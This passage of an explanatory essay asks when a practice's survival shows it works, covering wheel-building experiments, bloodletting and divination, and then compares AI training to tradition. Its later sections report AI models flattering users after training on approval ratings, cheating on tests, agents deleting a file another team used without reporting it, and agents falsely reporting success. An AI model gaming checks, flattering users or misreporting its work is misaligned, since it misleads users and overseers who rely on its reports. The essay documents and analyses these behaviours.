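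A person's test score, however, was related neither to the speed of their wheels nor to the quality of their theory. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong thing, because people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. This is a stronger objection to the Lille finding than the Lyon team's objection to the "no difference" option. If the test doesn't detect what people learn from building wheels, flat scores don't show that they learned nothing.

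The quality of the theories was correlated with speed, which the Gothenburg team take as a sign that people understood the wheel. But both improved along the chains, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. People can also pass on a good theory without understanding it. The 30 percent who repeated the misleading theory show how readily people adopt what they read.

Högberg and colleagues doubt that the experiment can measure thinking, and argue that it records only what people do. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and often didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. All had Western schooling and brought some general ideas about momentum and balance. A hunter who makes bows, by contrast, learns with his hands over many years, and his food depends on the result. Högberg and colleagues therefore reject the wheel as a model of how people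 developed bows or boats. Their doubts about measuring thinking apply equally to claims that participants did understand the wheel, including the claim they make themselves.

### Unnecessary or no help?

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two claims: that a technique can improve without its users understanding it any better, and that understanding doesn't help to improve it. Derex and Boyd defend only the first. In a reply to the Lyon researchers, they wrote that they had never said reasoning plays no role. Their earlier paper, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), supports this. They had people and simple computer programs produce virtual artefacts, and found that human reasoning was important for innovation. They also found that groups could make more complex artefacts than any person could make alone in the same time.

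On the Lyon side, Osiurak, Claidière and Federico go further in the opposite direction. They argue in *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* that even reproducing someone else's use of a tool requires causal understanding. If so, people hardly ever copy tool use without understanding it. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, finds their case compelling but their terms unclear, because they don't settle whether technical reasoning is ordinary reasoning applied to physical things or a special way of thinking. She also criticises the researchers who stress copying for defining it by its results without saying what happens in the copier's mind.

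To find out how much reasoning contributes, researchers have to take away people's chance to use it, because comparing speeds with test scores can't show this. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology* (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 900 people online. Some adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others saw only four sliders and a payment, but each setting paid exactly what the matching wheel would have earned. For a third group, the program had shuffled the payments among the settings. People in this group couldn't use one setting's payment to predict what similar settings would pay, so no theory could help. They could only try settings and return to the ones that paid well or pass them on.

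Earnings rose along the chains even with shuffled payments, by about 1.3 pence per generation on trials worth up to 40 pence. People whose payments followed the physics of the wheel earned about 11 pence more per trial, but they had that advantage from the beginning, and some of it was luck. Many people started by setting all four sliders equally far out, which on the wheel makes a balanced arrangement. Balanced arrangements always roll and pay 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.4 for unbalanced ones.

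Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which starting with a balanced arrangement gave no such advantage. They made one weight heavier and asked people for the slowest wheel that would still roll down. The benefit of having something to understand shrank to about 4 pence per trial and arose mainly in the first three generations. After that, the best arrangements were close to ones that would not roll at all, and a rough idea of how the wheel worked was no longer precise enough to find them. People who watched the wheel did no better than those who saw only the sliders, which doesn't fit well with the view that technical reasoning is a special ability.

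The data therefore suggest that causal reasoning is "beneficial yet dispensable", as Saral and colleagues put it. The shuffled payments show that keeping what works can be enough for some improvement, but they don't show how much of the improvement in a real bow came about this way. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the build-up of human know-how depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

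The wheel also differs from most real technologies in ways that matter to both sides. It has two relevant properties, whereas a bow has many, and a change that makes the arrow faster can make the bow vibrate more. A bow is therefore harder to understand, but more of the changes people try will also do harm. Students could copy an inherited wheel exactly by moving four sliders, but no apprentice bow-maker can copy a bow exactly. However, each generation was one person, who could lose a good design by handing on two bad trials. In a real community, other people would still have the design.

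The experiments also did not test whether understanding helps people adapt a technique to new conditions, because the rails and the goal never changed within a chain. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying works while conditions stay the same, but that adapting a technique to new ones often requires knowing why it worked.

Above all, every participant learned immediately and accurately how well each attempt had worked. They could tell which of two wheels was better, and keep it, without knowing why it was better. A Hadza hunter gets rougher feedback, and a Tukanoan cook gets none about slow cyanide poisoning. Derex and colleagues note that most real technologies give noisier feedback than their wheel does, and that noise makes arbitrary solutions last longer.

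## When does the survival of a practice show that it works?

Few traditions give results as clear as those in the wheel experiments, yet people often treat the age of a practice as proof of its value. In *Dr. Adams on Periodical Blood-Letting* (1815), a British doctor defended the fading custom of letting some blood every year or two, at least for certain patients. Adams admitted that people had once done this more than they needed to, but he thought such a universal custom must have come from "some real or supposed advantage". By allowing that the advantage might only be supposed, he undermined much of his argument, since an imaginary advantage can keep a custom going as well as a real one.

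How much survival shows depends on how often useless practices survive too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds that it works, given survival = odds beforehand × P(survives if it works) / P(survives if it doesn't)

Suppose that 90 percent of effective remedies last a century, and so do 60 percent of useless ones. Learning that a remedy has lasted a century then multiplies the odds that it works by 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2. If only 5 percent of useless remedies lasted that long, even odds would become 18 to 1. Nobody knows these rates for real traditions, but researchers can give a useless habit a chance to spread under conditions they set up and see whether it does.

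### Feeding the plants

Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, did this with 480 people online. Each person had six trials at feeding a virtual field of nine plants with up to 16 nutrients. A blue nutrient cost 2 units, a yellow one 6 and a red one 10. The colours made no other difference, and a second nutrient on the same plant did nothing:

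score = 72 + u × (number of plants fed) − (cost of nutrients)

Here u is a random number between 60 and 100, redrawn for each trial. The best solution is one blue nutrient per plant, which costs 18 units and scores 774 on average. Participants knew that chance affected their scores but didn't know the formula.

The researchers arranged people in 40 chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. After the last trial, everyone wrote a piece of advice. People in the next generation saw the three pieces of advice and each writer's final score, then chose one writer to follow. They could look at that writer's solution while they worked.

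In half the chains, the plants had different shapes but were all grey. In the other half, the same plants had the same payoffs but also had colours. Some were blue, yellow or red, like the nutrients, and the rest were green, purple or orange, which painters get by mixing those three.

With grey plants, the solutions people handed on improved by about 17 points per generation and became cheaper. With coloured plants, the estimated gain was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Many people with coloured plants gave each plant the nutrient of its own colour, or the two that mix to make that colour. This feeds all nine plants but costs about five times as much as the best solution. The most common colour-matching solution made up 38 of the 240 solutions handed on. With grey plants, no solution appeared more than seven times, and the two most common used only blue nutrients.

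People in the coloured chains did pay attention to results. They chose the highest scorer of the three 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the grey chains, a difference that chance could explain. But they tried fewer different solutions, averaging 4.6 in six trials compared with 5.4 in the grey chains. Choosing the highest scorer doesn't help much when all three people are matching colours.

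Chance also made it harder to notice that matching colours lowered scores. By the formula, a colour-matched field scores about 80 points less than the best solution on average, while chance can move the score of a fully fed field by up to 360. A single colour-matched trial would therefore beat a single trial of the best solution about 30 percent of the time. Someone who tried nine blue nutrients once could easily have got a low score and gone back to matching. The grey chains improved despite the same noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Noise did more harm where people already had an attractive theory to go back to.

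The gain per generation was larger with grey plants, but the size of the difference is uncertain, anywhere from 1 to 28 points. The coloured chains may have been improving slowly, and they ran for only four generations. Participants may also have reasoned that the game's designer had coloured the plants for a purpose, which is a sensible guess about a game. But people have made similar guesses outside games. The old doctrine of signatures, for example, held that a herb that looks like a part of the body can treat that part.

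Singh, one of the researchers, had already proposed a general theory of this kind in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*. Singh argues that people adopt and pass on whatever seems to them to serve their goals, so their practices gradually come to seem more effective. On this theory, the same process produces both good tools and magic. A hunter who compares two bows can see much of what he needs to know, so the bow that seems better usually is. But people can believe for centuries that a treatment for an illness works when it doesn't.

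### Bloodletting

European healers bled their patients from antiquity until the late nineteenth century. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015) considered three possible explanations for its success: that it worked, that prestigious ancient physicians had recommended it, and that people find the idea naturally attractive. They found bloodletting in anthropological records of many unrelated cultures, which used it in different ways for different complaints. The prestige of Greek and Roman doctors can't explain its use by people who had never heard of them. If bloodletting had spread because it cured something, we would expect these cultures to agree more about what it cured. Many of them did share the idea that the body contains bad blood that must come out.

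To test the third explanation, Miton and her colleagues had Americans pass stories along chains, each person retelling the version they had received. Stories about bloodletting lasted longer than stories about some other common therapies, and a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting. When the healer in a story cut the patient far from the pain, later tellers tended to move the cut closer to it. Healers in most of the recorded cultures also cut near the pain. These experiments show that the idea of bloodletting is easy to remember and to reinvent. They are weaker evidence about why patients agreed to it, because letting someone open a vein is a bigger step than retelling a story.

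Doctors who bled their patients saw what happened to them but drew the wrong conclusions. In 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after an opponent stabbed him through the chest. The hospital bled him at once to prevent inflammation, and over the following weeks its staff took about 4.8 litres in all, not counting what the leeches drew. He recovered, and his doctor credited the bleeding with saving his life. The doctor had no similar patient who had not been bled to compare him with, and when a patient died, he could blame the wound.

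In the 1830s the physician Pierre Louis made the missing comparison and found that bleeding did nothing for pneumonia. Some colleagues trusted tradition and their own experience over his figures and refused to give up the treatment. In 1838 a British reviewer of a German book against excessive bleeding thought its author far too worried. The review, *On the Injurious Consequences of Unnecessary and Immoderate Bloodletting*, described the treatment's suitability as "fully demonstrated" in Britain, even in cases the author objected to. Doctors still remove blood for a few conditions, such as an inherited disorder in which the body stores too much iron, where they can check the effect by measuring the iron.

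When a practice turns out not to do what people say it does, scholars often look for another function. The philosopher K. Codell Carter argued that nineteenth-century treatments such as bleeding reinforced social and moral norms. *The Open Body Closed*, a study of Swedish medicine, calls this claim problematic. Saral and colleagues object more generally that a costly practice can last without a hidden benefit, as the colour-matchers' practice did.

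### Caribou bones and bound feet

The best-known case of a proposed hidden benefit is that of the Naskapi, who hunted caribou in Labrador. To decide where to hunt, they heated a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked, then held it in a set position and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map. Henrich suggests this helped them by making their choice of hunting ground random.

His reasoning comes from game theory, because hunters are looking for caribou that are trying to avoid them. Suppose there are two valleys, one to the north and one to the south, and the caribou learn to avoid the one that a hunter favours. If he goes north on 70 percent of days, the caribou will stay in the south, and he will find them only on the other 30 percent. If he chooses by flipping a fair coin, they can't learn to avoid him, and he finds them half the time. People are bad at acting randomly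 and tend to return to places where they have had success, whereas the cracks in a bone don't depend on where earlier hunts succeeded.

No one has shown that the ritual worked this way. For it to work, the cracks would have to point in varied directions, but shoulder blades are much the same shape and might tend to crack in the same places. The hunters would have to follow the bone even when they had fresh news of a herd. And the caribou would have to react to hunters more than to food, weather or their own migration routes, because otherwise a recent sighting would be useful and choosing at random would ignore it. In the text that the University of Notre Dame reprints, Henrich writes only that the rituals "may have" helped in this way, but the university's introduction to the passage states the idea as fact.

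Divination can also last without helping anyone. *The cultural evolution of epistemic practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) models how people can come to overrate it by starting with a strong belief in it, hearing less about its failures than its successes, or assuming that everyone who consults a diviner believes in the method. In China, specialists interpreted dreams for emperors for over 2,000 years, and official reports from the time appear to confirm that the dreams were accurate (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023, *What Makes Us Smart?*).

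A practice may also do what some people want while harming others. For centuries, until the early twentieth century, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones deformed. Binding was painful and often made walking difficult for the rest of their lives. One common explanation is that small feet helped a girl to marry well. If so, a family that stopped alone would have hurt its daughter's marriage prospects, even though all the girls would have been better off if every family had stopped. Another explanation is that binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork that brought in money. On either account, the practice lasted because it served the parents who chose it or the families looking for brides, so its long history is no evidence that it was good for the girls.

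### Useless steps inside useful routines

Psychologists call it overimitation when people copy visibly irrelevant steps, as some did when getting a toy out of a box. Henrich adds that people copy such steps more readily from older and more prestigious people, and that when a task is opaque enough, the tendency grows with the copier's age.

A species that depends on long routines might copy so closely because small errors add up over many steps and generations. Suppose a routine has ten necessary steps and each learner has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right. The routine reaches the next generation intact about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰) and survives ten generations less than 1 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If learners get each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it survives ten generations about 90 percent of the time. But a useless eleventh step, copied just as carefully,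 is as likely to survive as any of the others.

A community can also keep a routine without such exact copying. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens describes a model by Henrich and Boyd in which learners are especially inclined to adopt whatever most people do. This keeps a common practice common even when individuals copy badly, whether or not the practice is any good.

A routine's success is therefore evidence for the routine as a whole, but only weak evidence for any one step. To find out whether the grandmother's words helped protect the grain in the imaginary village, someone would have to leave them out and see what happened. A villager who can check the grain every week can do this fairly safely, unlike a cook whose shortcut might cause slow poisoning.

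### Experts who can't explain themselves

Psychologists have studied the same problem in individuals. Daniel Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studies of firefighters and others whose intuition is often right. They worked together for several years expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set two conditions for trusting a judgement that an expert cannot explain. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

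Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but at first they could not say how. Researchers went through cases with them and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't meet the first condition, and experience doesn't make up for that. Their confidence isn't reliable evidence of skill either, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same.

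Fast feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting people.

### Four conditions

An expert learns within one career, while a tradition passes through many people who each see a small part of the results. Judging a tradition by its survival therefore requires something about how people copy it and how many separate attempts lie behind it. Four conditions make survival stronger evidence, and they apply to anything that trial and retention have shaped, trained AI models included:

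- **Prompt and accurate feedback.** People can soon tell whether an attempt succeeded, and luck doesn't often mislead them.
- **The right outcome.** What makes people keep the practice is the result that they, and those it affects, want from it.
- **Many independent trials.** Different people have tried different versions without all starting from the same idea.
- **Faithful copying.** Learners reproduce a good version closely enough to keep it.

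The last of these helps only in combination with the others. Without them, careful copying preserves mistakes.

It is easy to overestimate how independently communities have tested a practice. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that in a closely connected population, an inferior solution can spread and improve so fast that it prevents better ones from taking hold. Electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900, but the Model T of 1908 beat them on price and range, and electric cars nearly vanished for a century. Communities that have never met may not be independent either. Lewens explains that a practice can keep reappearing because people's minds and bodies are alike, without anyone copying it closely. Dozens of unrelated cultures practised bloodletting, but if the idea of bad blood comes easily to people everywhere, most of those cases repeat the same guess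 and should not be counted as separate successful trials.

Survival is the weakest evidence that a practice works in the case of rain magic. Singh (2018) argues in *The cultural evolution of shamanism* that people select the superstitions that seem best at controlling uncertain events such as rain and disease. Suppose that rain has a 30 percent chance of falling each week, whatever anyone does, and that a village repeats its ritual every week until it rains. Rain will follow within four weeks 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and the ritual will always seem to work eventually. Boudry (2017) similarly argues in *Enjoying your cultural cheesecake* that beliefs spread better if they can withstand apparent refutation and are occasionally confirmed.

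| Practice | Prompt, accurate feedback | Right outcome | Independent trials | Faithful copying | What survival supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow-making | Good for whether a bow shoots well, poorer for small changes in design | Yes: hunters want arrows that hit and kill | Many makers and shots, but a shared design | Close, though never exact | The bow works; each detail of it may not matter |
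| Manioc processing | Good for bitterness and sudden illness, almost none for slow poisoning | Partly: cooks want good bread, and the wait also removes cyanide | Many households, but neighbours share a routine | Close | The early steps work; the case for the wait rests on chemistry |
| Bloodletting | Quick but misleading, since many patients recover anyway | No: people keep what seems to cure | Many cultures, but perhaps one shared intuition | Loose: methods and uses vary widely | Very little |
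| Rain magic | Misleading, since rain comes eventually | No: people keep what seems to bring rain | Few real tests, since the ritual doesn't affect the weather | Varies | Almost nothing |

These ratings are rough, and a practice that rates poorly may still work, as the Naskapi ritual might have. To find out whether such a practice works, researchers have to measure its effects directly, as Dufour did with the cyanide in manioc and Louis did with pneumonia patients.

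## Is training an AI model like the evolution of a tradition?

Training keeps whatever scores well, much as a community keeps whatever seems to work. Some writers conclude that a trained AI model deserves part of the trust that people place in old customs. The AI researcher Andrew Trask makes this case boldly in *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*. He recalls that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried and failed to build AI out of logical rules, and that AI began to work when they turned to training networks over a few trillion guesses. Trask thinks a network's knowledge therefore comes, like a culture's, from a vast number of trials that weeded out whatever failed. He compares it to Jewish ritual hand-washing, which people practised long before anyone knew about germs.

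Trask's best point is that the evidence for an inherited practice is spread across everyone who tried it before, so a sceptic who asks for proof and gets none may wrongly conclude that nothing supports it. By the same reasoning, a network's success on its training examples is evidence for what it learned, even if no one can state what that is.

Trask also contrasts scientific studies, which test a narrow claim quickly, with traditions, which are tested over centuries by famine, plague, war and child-rearing all at once. He says a narrow test can mislead, and he groups AI with tradition. By his own criterion, AI belongs with scientific studies, because training has no equivalent of a famine. It checks outputs against a chosen measure and produces a result within months.

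A belief can also stay in the weights without lowering the error, contrary to what Trask writes. Each adjustment follows the slope of the error, so training doesn't move a weight if changing it makes no difference on any example. Some developers also shrink all the weights slightly during training, but a behaviour that would appear only in situations the examples never cover can still survive, like the grandmother's words over the grain bin. Trask also offers no data for his claim that people who washed their hands fared better, and the same kind of claim failed for spices.

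Dean Ball reaches a similar view from economics. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, he calls neural networks "emergent orders", organised systems, such as markets, that people's actions produce without anyone designing them. He also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that predicting what some systems will do takes at least as much computation as running them. Ball expects that parts of any network will never have an explanation that satisfies human reason, and he quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who feared that much of what networks represent might be too rare to detect. But Ball also expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

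A reader objected that a network adapts during training but not afterwards. Ball answered that the finished model is a frozen kind of emergent order. That answer greatly weakens the case for trusting a model as one would a custom, because people keep correcting a custom while they use it. Ball's argument from irreducibility is also too weak, because irreducibility rules out only a shortcut to every output, and a useful explanation can cover much less than that. For example, the concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero helped grandmasters, though they did not predict its every move.

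### Burke, Hayek and Chesterton's fence

The argument that customs contain more knowledge than their followers can state is much older than AI. The politician Edmund Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against revolutionaries who were redesigning a country from first principles. He thought each person's reason was limited, and that people did better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Burke held that a state unable to change could not preserve itself, but he urged great caution before pulling down an institution that had served tolerably for ages, or building a new one without tried models to follow. A company that installs an untried AI system is doing what Burke warned against.

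Ball takes the idea of emergent orders from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who tried to explain how such knowledge could arise without a planner. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek described how a shortage of tin raises its price, which leads manufacturers to use less of it even though most never learn why it is scarce. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued similarly that groups with useful rules of conduct prosper and others imitate them, so a rule can spread even if nobody understands its benefits. He did not think every surviving rule was a good one, and remarked in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that cockroaches have also survived for a long time.

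The essayist G. K. Chesterton gave the argument its most famous image in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer comes to a fence across a road and wants to clear it away because he sees no use for it. Chesterton would tell him to go away and think, and might let him destroy the fence once he can say what it is for. The reasoning depends on a premise that people who cite the fence often leave out, which is that somebody put it up and had some reason to think it would do somebody good.

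Chesterton's rule requires anyone who wants to remove an old arrangement to first find out what it does. The rule doesn't show that the old arrangement is useful, and it gives no support to a new one. Suppose a hospital wants to replace its nurses' routine for spotting infections with a new AI system. Under the rule, the people who want to end the routine have to find out what it does. The rule gives them no reason to trust the AI system just because it is also hard to explain.

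If the hospital then relies on the system for ten years, someone who wants to switch it off should first ask what has come to depend on it. Even then, Chesterton's premise would apply only in part, because somebody had a reason to install the system but nobody had a reason for each behaviour it learned in training.

Many models also change too often to build up a history. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in one year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. If a village changed its manioc routine every ten weeks, it could not cite its ancestors' long experience as a reason to trust the current version.

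### Training and tradition compared

| | Tradition | Trained AI model | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Many repetitions, few deliberate variations | Up to trillions of scored guesses | AI |
| Quality of feedback | Often slow and noisy, sometimes absent | Fast and consistent, but only about the chosen measure | AI, if the measure is right |
| What selection rewards | A mixture of health, prestige, taste and appeal | Whatever developers can score | Depends on the task |
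| Time horizon | Years to centuries | Usually one answer or one task | Tradition |
| Independent lineages | Many communities, though neighbours copy one another | A few developers with similar data and methods | Tradition |
| Who suffers from failures | Often those who adopt the practice, and their children | Hardly anyone during training; users and others afterwards | AI while learning, tradition in use |
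| Copying, resetting and experimenting | Slow, costly or impossible | Quick and exact | AI |

A tradition can involve as many trials as AI training, but fewer of them provide a chance to learn something new. If 100 households process manioc every day for a thousand years, they do so 36.5 million times, somewhat more than the 30 million expert moves from which AlphaGo first learned. But almost all these households repeat the routine they know, so few of the repetitions compare one version with another, whereas every one of AlphaGo's examples could adjust its weights.

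Fast feedback has a drawback too, because a rating that a user gives seconds after reading advice can't reflect what happens when the user follows it. A tradition lasts long enough for slow harm to reduce the number of people who practise it, even if none of them works out the cause. This is a crude way to correct a mistake, and the manioc case suggests it can take generations, but training on immediate ratings has no equivalent.

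The number of separate lineages matters because a million copies of a model amount to one attempt. Even models from different companies aren't fully independent, since they learn from much of the same online text by similar methods. They also share faults. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time. Models can therefore agree because they share a mistake, as cultures probably did about bad blood.

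A Tukanoan mother eats the bread she makes, so if it makes her family ill, she has a reason to change her method and her neighbours have a reason not to copy it. A company that offers medical advice through a chatbot may lose customers if the advice is bad, but only if they notice. Traditions don't always have this advantage, since the parents who had their daughters' feet bound did not bear the pain themselves. A network can also make a trillion bad guesses during training without harming anyone, whereas Trask admits that people died from the mistakes that shaped traditions.

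Nobody can rerun Tukanoan history without the two-day wait, but researchers can save a copy of a network, change one thing and compare the results. Ball points out that they can also measure everything inside it exactly. This ease of study may be AI's greatest advantage. But easy copying also spreads mistakes quickly. A bad update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, could reach more people in a weekend than a bad recipe would in centuries.

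### Approval and flattery

Developers want a chatbot to give good advice, but they usually can't score that, so they score a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI used signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

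Such an addition can change what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer gets 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 7 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent of the reward and approval for 20, the honest answer wins by 8.2 to 7.4. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 8 to 7, so the model can learn to flatter people without anyone having decided that it should.

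OpenAI thinks something like this happened. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The company went with the users' approval and finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

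The testers' unease was a judgement they couldn't fully explain, and it was better than the measurements. OpenAI hasn't reported how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so the case doesn't show that it should always follow such hunches. The case does show the value of being able to reset a model, since no society could have gone back to its old ways in a day. But resetting helped only because someone noticed the flattery, which was unusually obvious. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

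Milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Their 2025 preprint describes one test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had voted against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. Counting all of these as flattery assumes that the forum was right, and some of its verdicts were probably harsh.

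The preprint's experiments give better evidence about selection. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI model. Those who got the flattering model became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

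More recent models still have the problem. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had an AI system play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation went on. In models whose written reasoning was accessible, the reasoning often still contained the correct position when the answer conceded the point, so those models hadn't simply lacked the knowledge. Huang's results don't show that approval ratings caused this, since a model could also learn to give way from polite human writing.

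Traditions have the same weakness. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, note that ideas survive partly because they are easy to learn and appealing. Singh's theory that people keep whatever seems to serve their goals describes training on approval quite well. A proxy can also do good by luck, as it did when people who liked sourdough-like bread kept a step that removes cyanide. But a cook who wants better bread tries a few changes in a lifetime, while training adjusts every weight to raise the score, so training is much more likely to find behaviours that score well without serving the goal.

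### Scores and cheating

Exact scores don't solve this. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools, may have to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can write a correct program or tamper with the tests. Suppose honest work passes with probability p, and a cheat always passes unless a check catches it, with probability c, and gives it a score of zero. Cheating then scores better on average whenever

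1 − c > p

If honest work succeeds 40 percent of the time, the check has to catch more than 60 percent of cheats to make honesty the better policy. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds 5 percent of the time, the check has to catch more than 95 percent. Training can reinforce a cheat only after the model has tried it, but models do try cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of AI, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, a model concludes that a hack "can satisfy the test".

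The usual name for this is reward hacking, and its frequency varies enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. In one scenario, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. These are some of Gray Swan's results:

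| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These estimates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Still, chance can't explain a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent, so selection by score doesn't always produce a model that cheats often. The lower rates of some newer models suggest that developers can reduce cheating, but the results don't show how they did it or whether cheating would stay low on other tasks.

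Cheating also happens outside tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

Agents that work together can pass cheats on to one another, so cultural evolution is more than an analogy here. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Like the children who copied useless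 steps to open a box, many agents copied what they saw even when they had been told it was wrong. Vaid established this by changing only the label on the cheat, which would be very hard to do in a human community.

### What a trained model inherits

Some of the wisdom in a model may come directly from traditions. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, rather than treating them as minds of their own. Such institutions condense what many people know into a form that others can use. On this view, a chatbot that explains how to prepare bitter manioc is passing on the growers' knowledge, and their experience is the reason to trust the explanation.

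But the written record includes Adams's defence of bloodletting as well as the manioc routine, and it omits much of what people showed one another but never wrote down. Farrell and colleagues add that models tend to be least accurate about situations that were rare or absent in their data. Their account also fits models that have only learned to predict human text better than it fits agents that developers have since trained on tasks. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so it had no tradition to inherit.

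A machine's behaviour can, however, become part of a human tradition. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee. Players copied the program but also developed moves that differed from both its moves and those of earlier players. The measure of quality came from a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, so part of the rise could simply reflect players' moves becoming more like that program's. Still, professionals have now tried these ideas in their own games, where losing has consequences for them.

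How far the case for trusting tradition applies to an AI model depends on what its training rewarded. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning at Go, which is what players want, and every game showed whether it had won. Its training is therefore better evidence that its moves work than most traditions have for their customs. When a chatbot is trained partly on approval, millions of good ratings mainly show that people like its answers. Burke and Chesterton also respected traditions for their age, a reason that doesn't apply to either program. But people can experiment on a model far more freely than on any custom, and these experiments are useful only if they measure something other than the score the model was trained to raise.

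## Can people or AI systems say why they act as they do?

Asking a model why it did something is easier than running experiments on it, which take time and skill. But a model's explanation, like a person's, can be plausible without being faithful to what caused the behaviour. Nobody can tell whether it is faithful without knowing the cause, so psychologists and AI researchers both introduce a cause themselves, check that it changes what people or models do, and see whether it appears in their explanations.

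### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many experiments in which people failed to identify what had influenced their behaviour. In the best-known one, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

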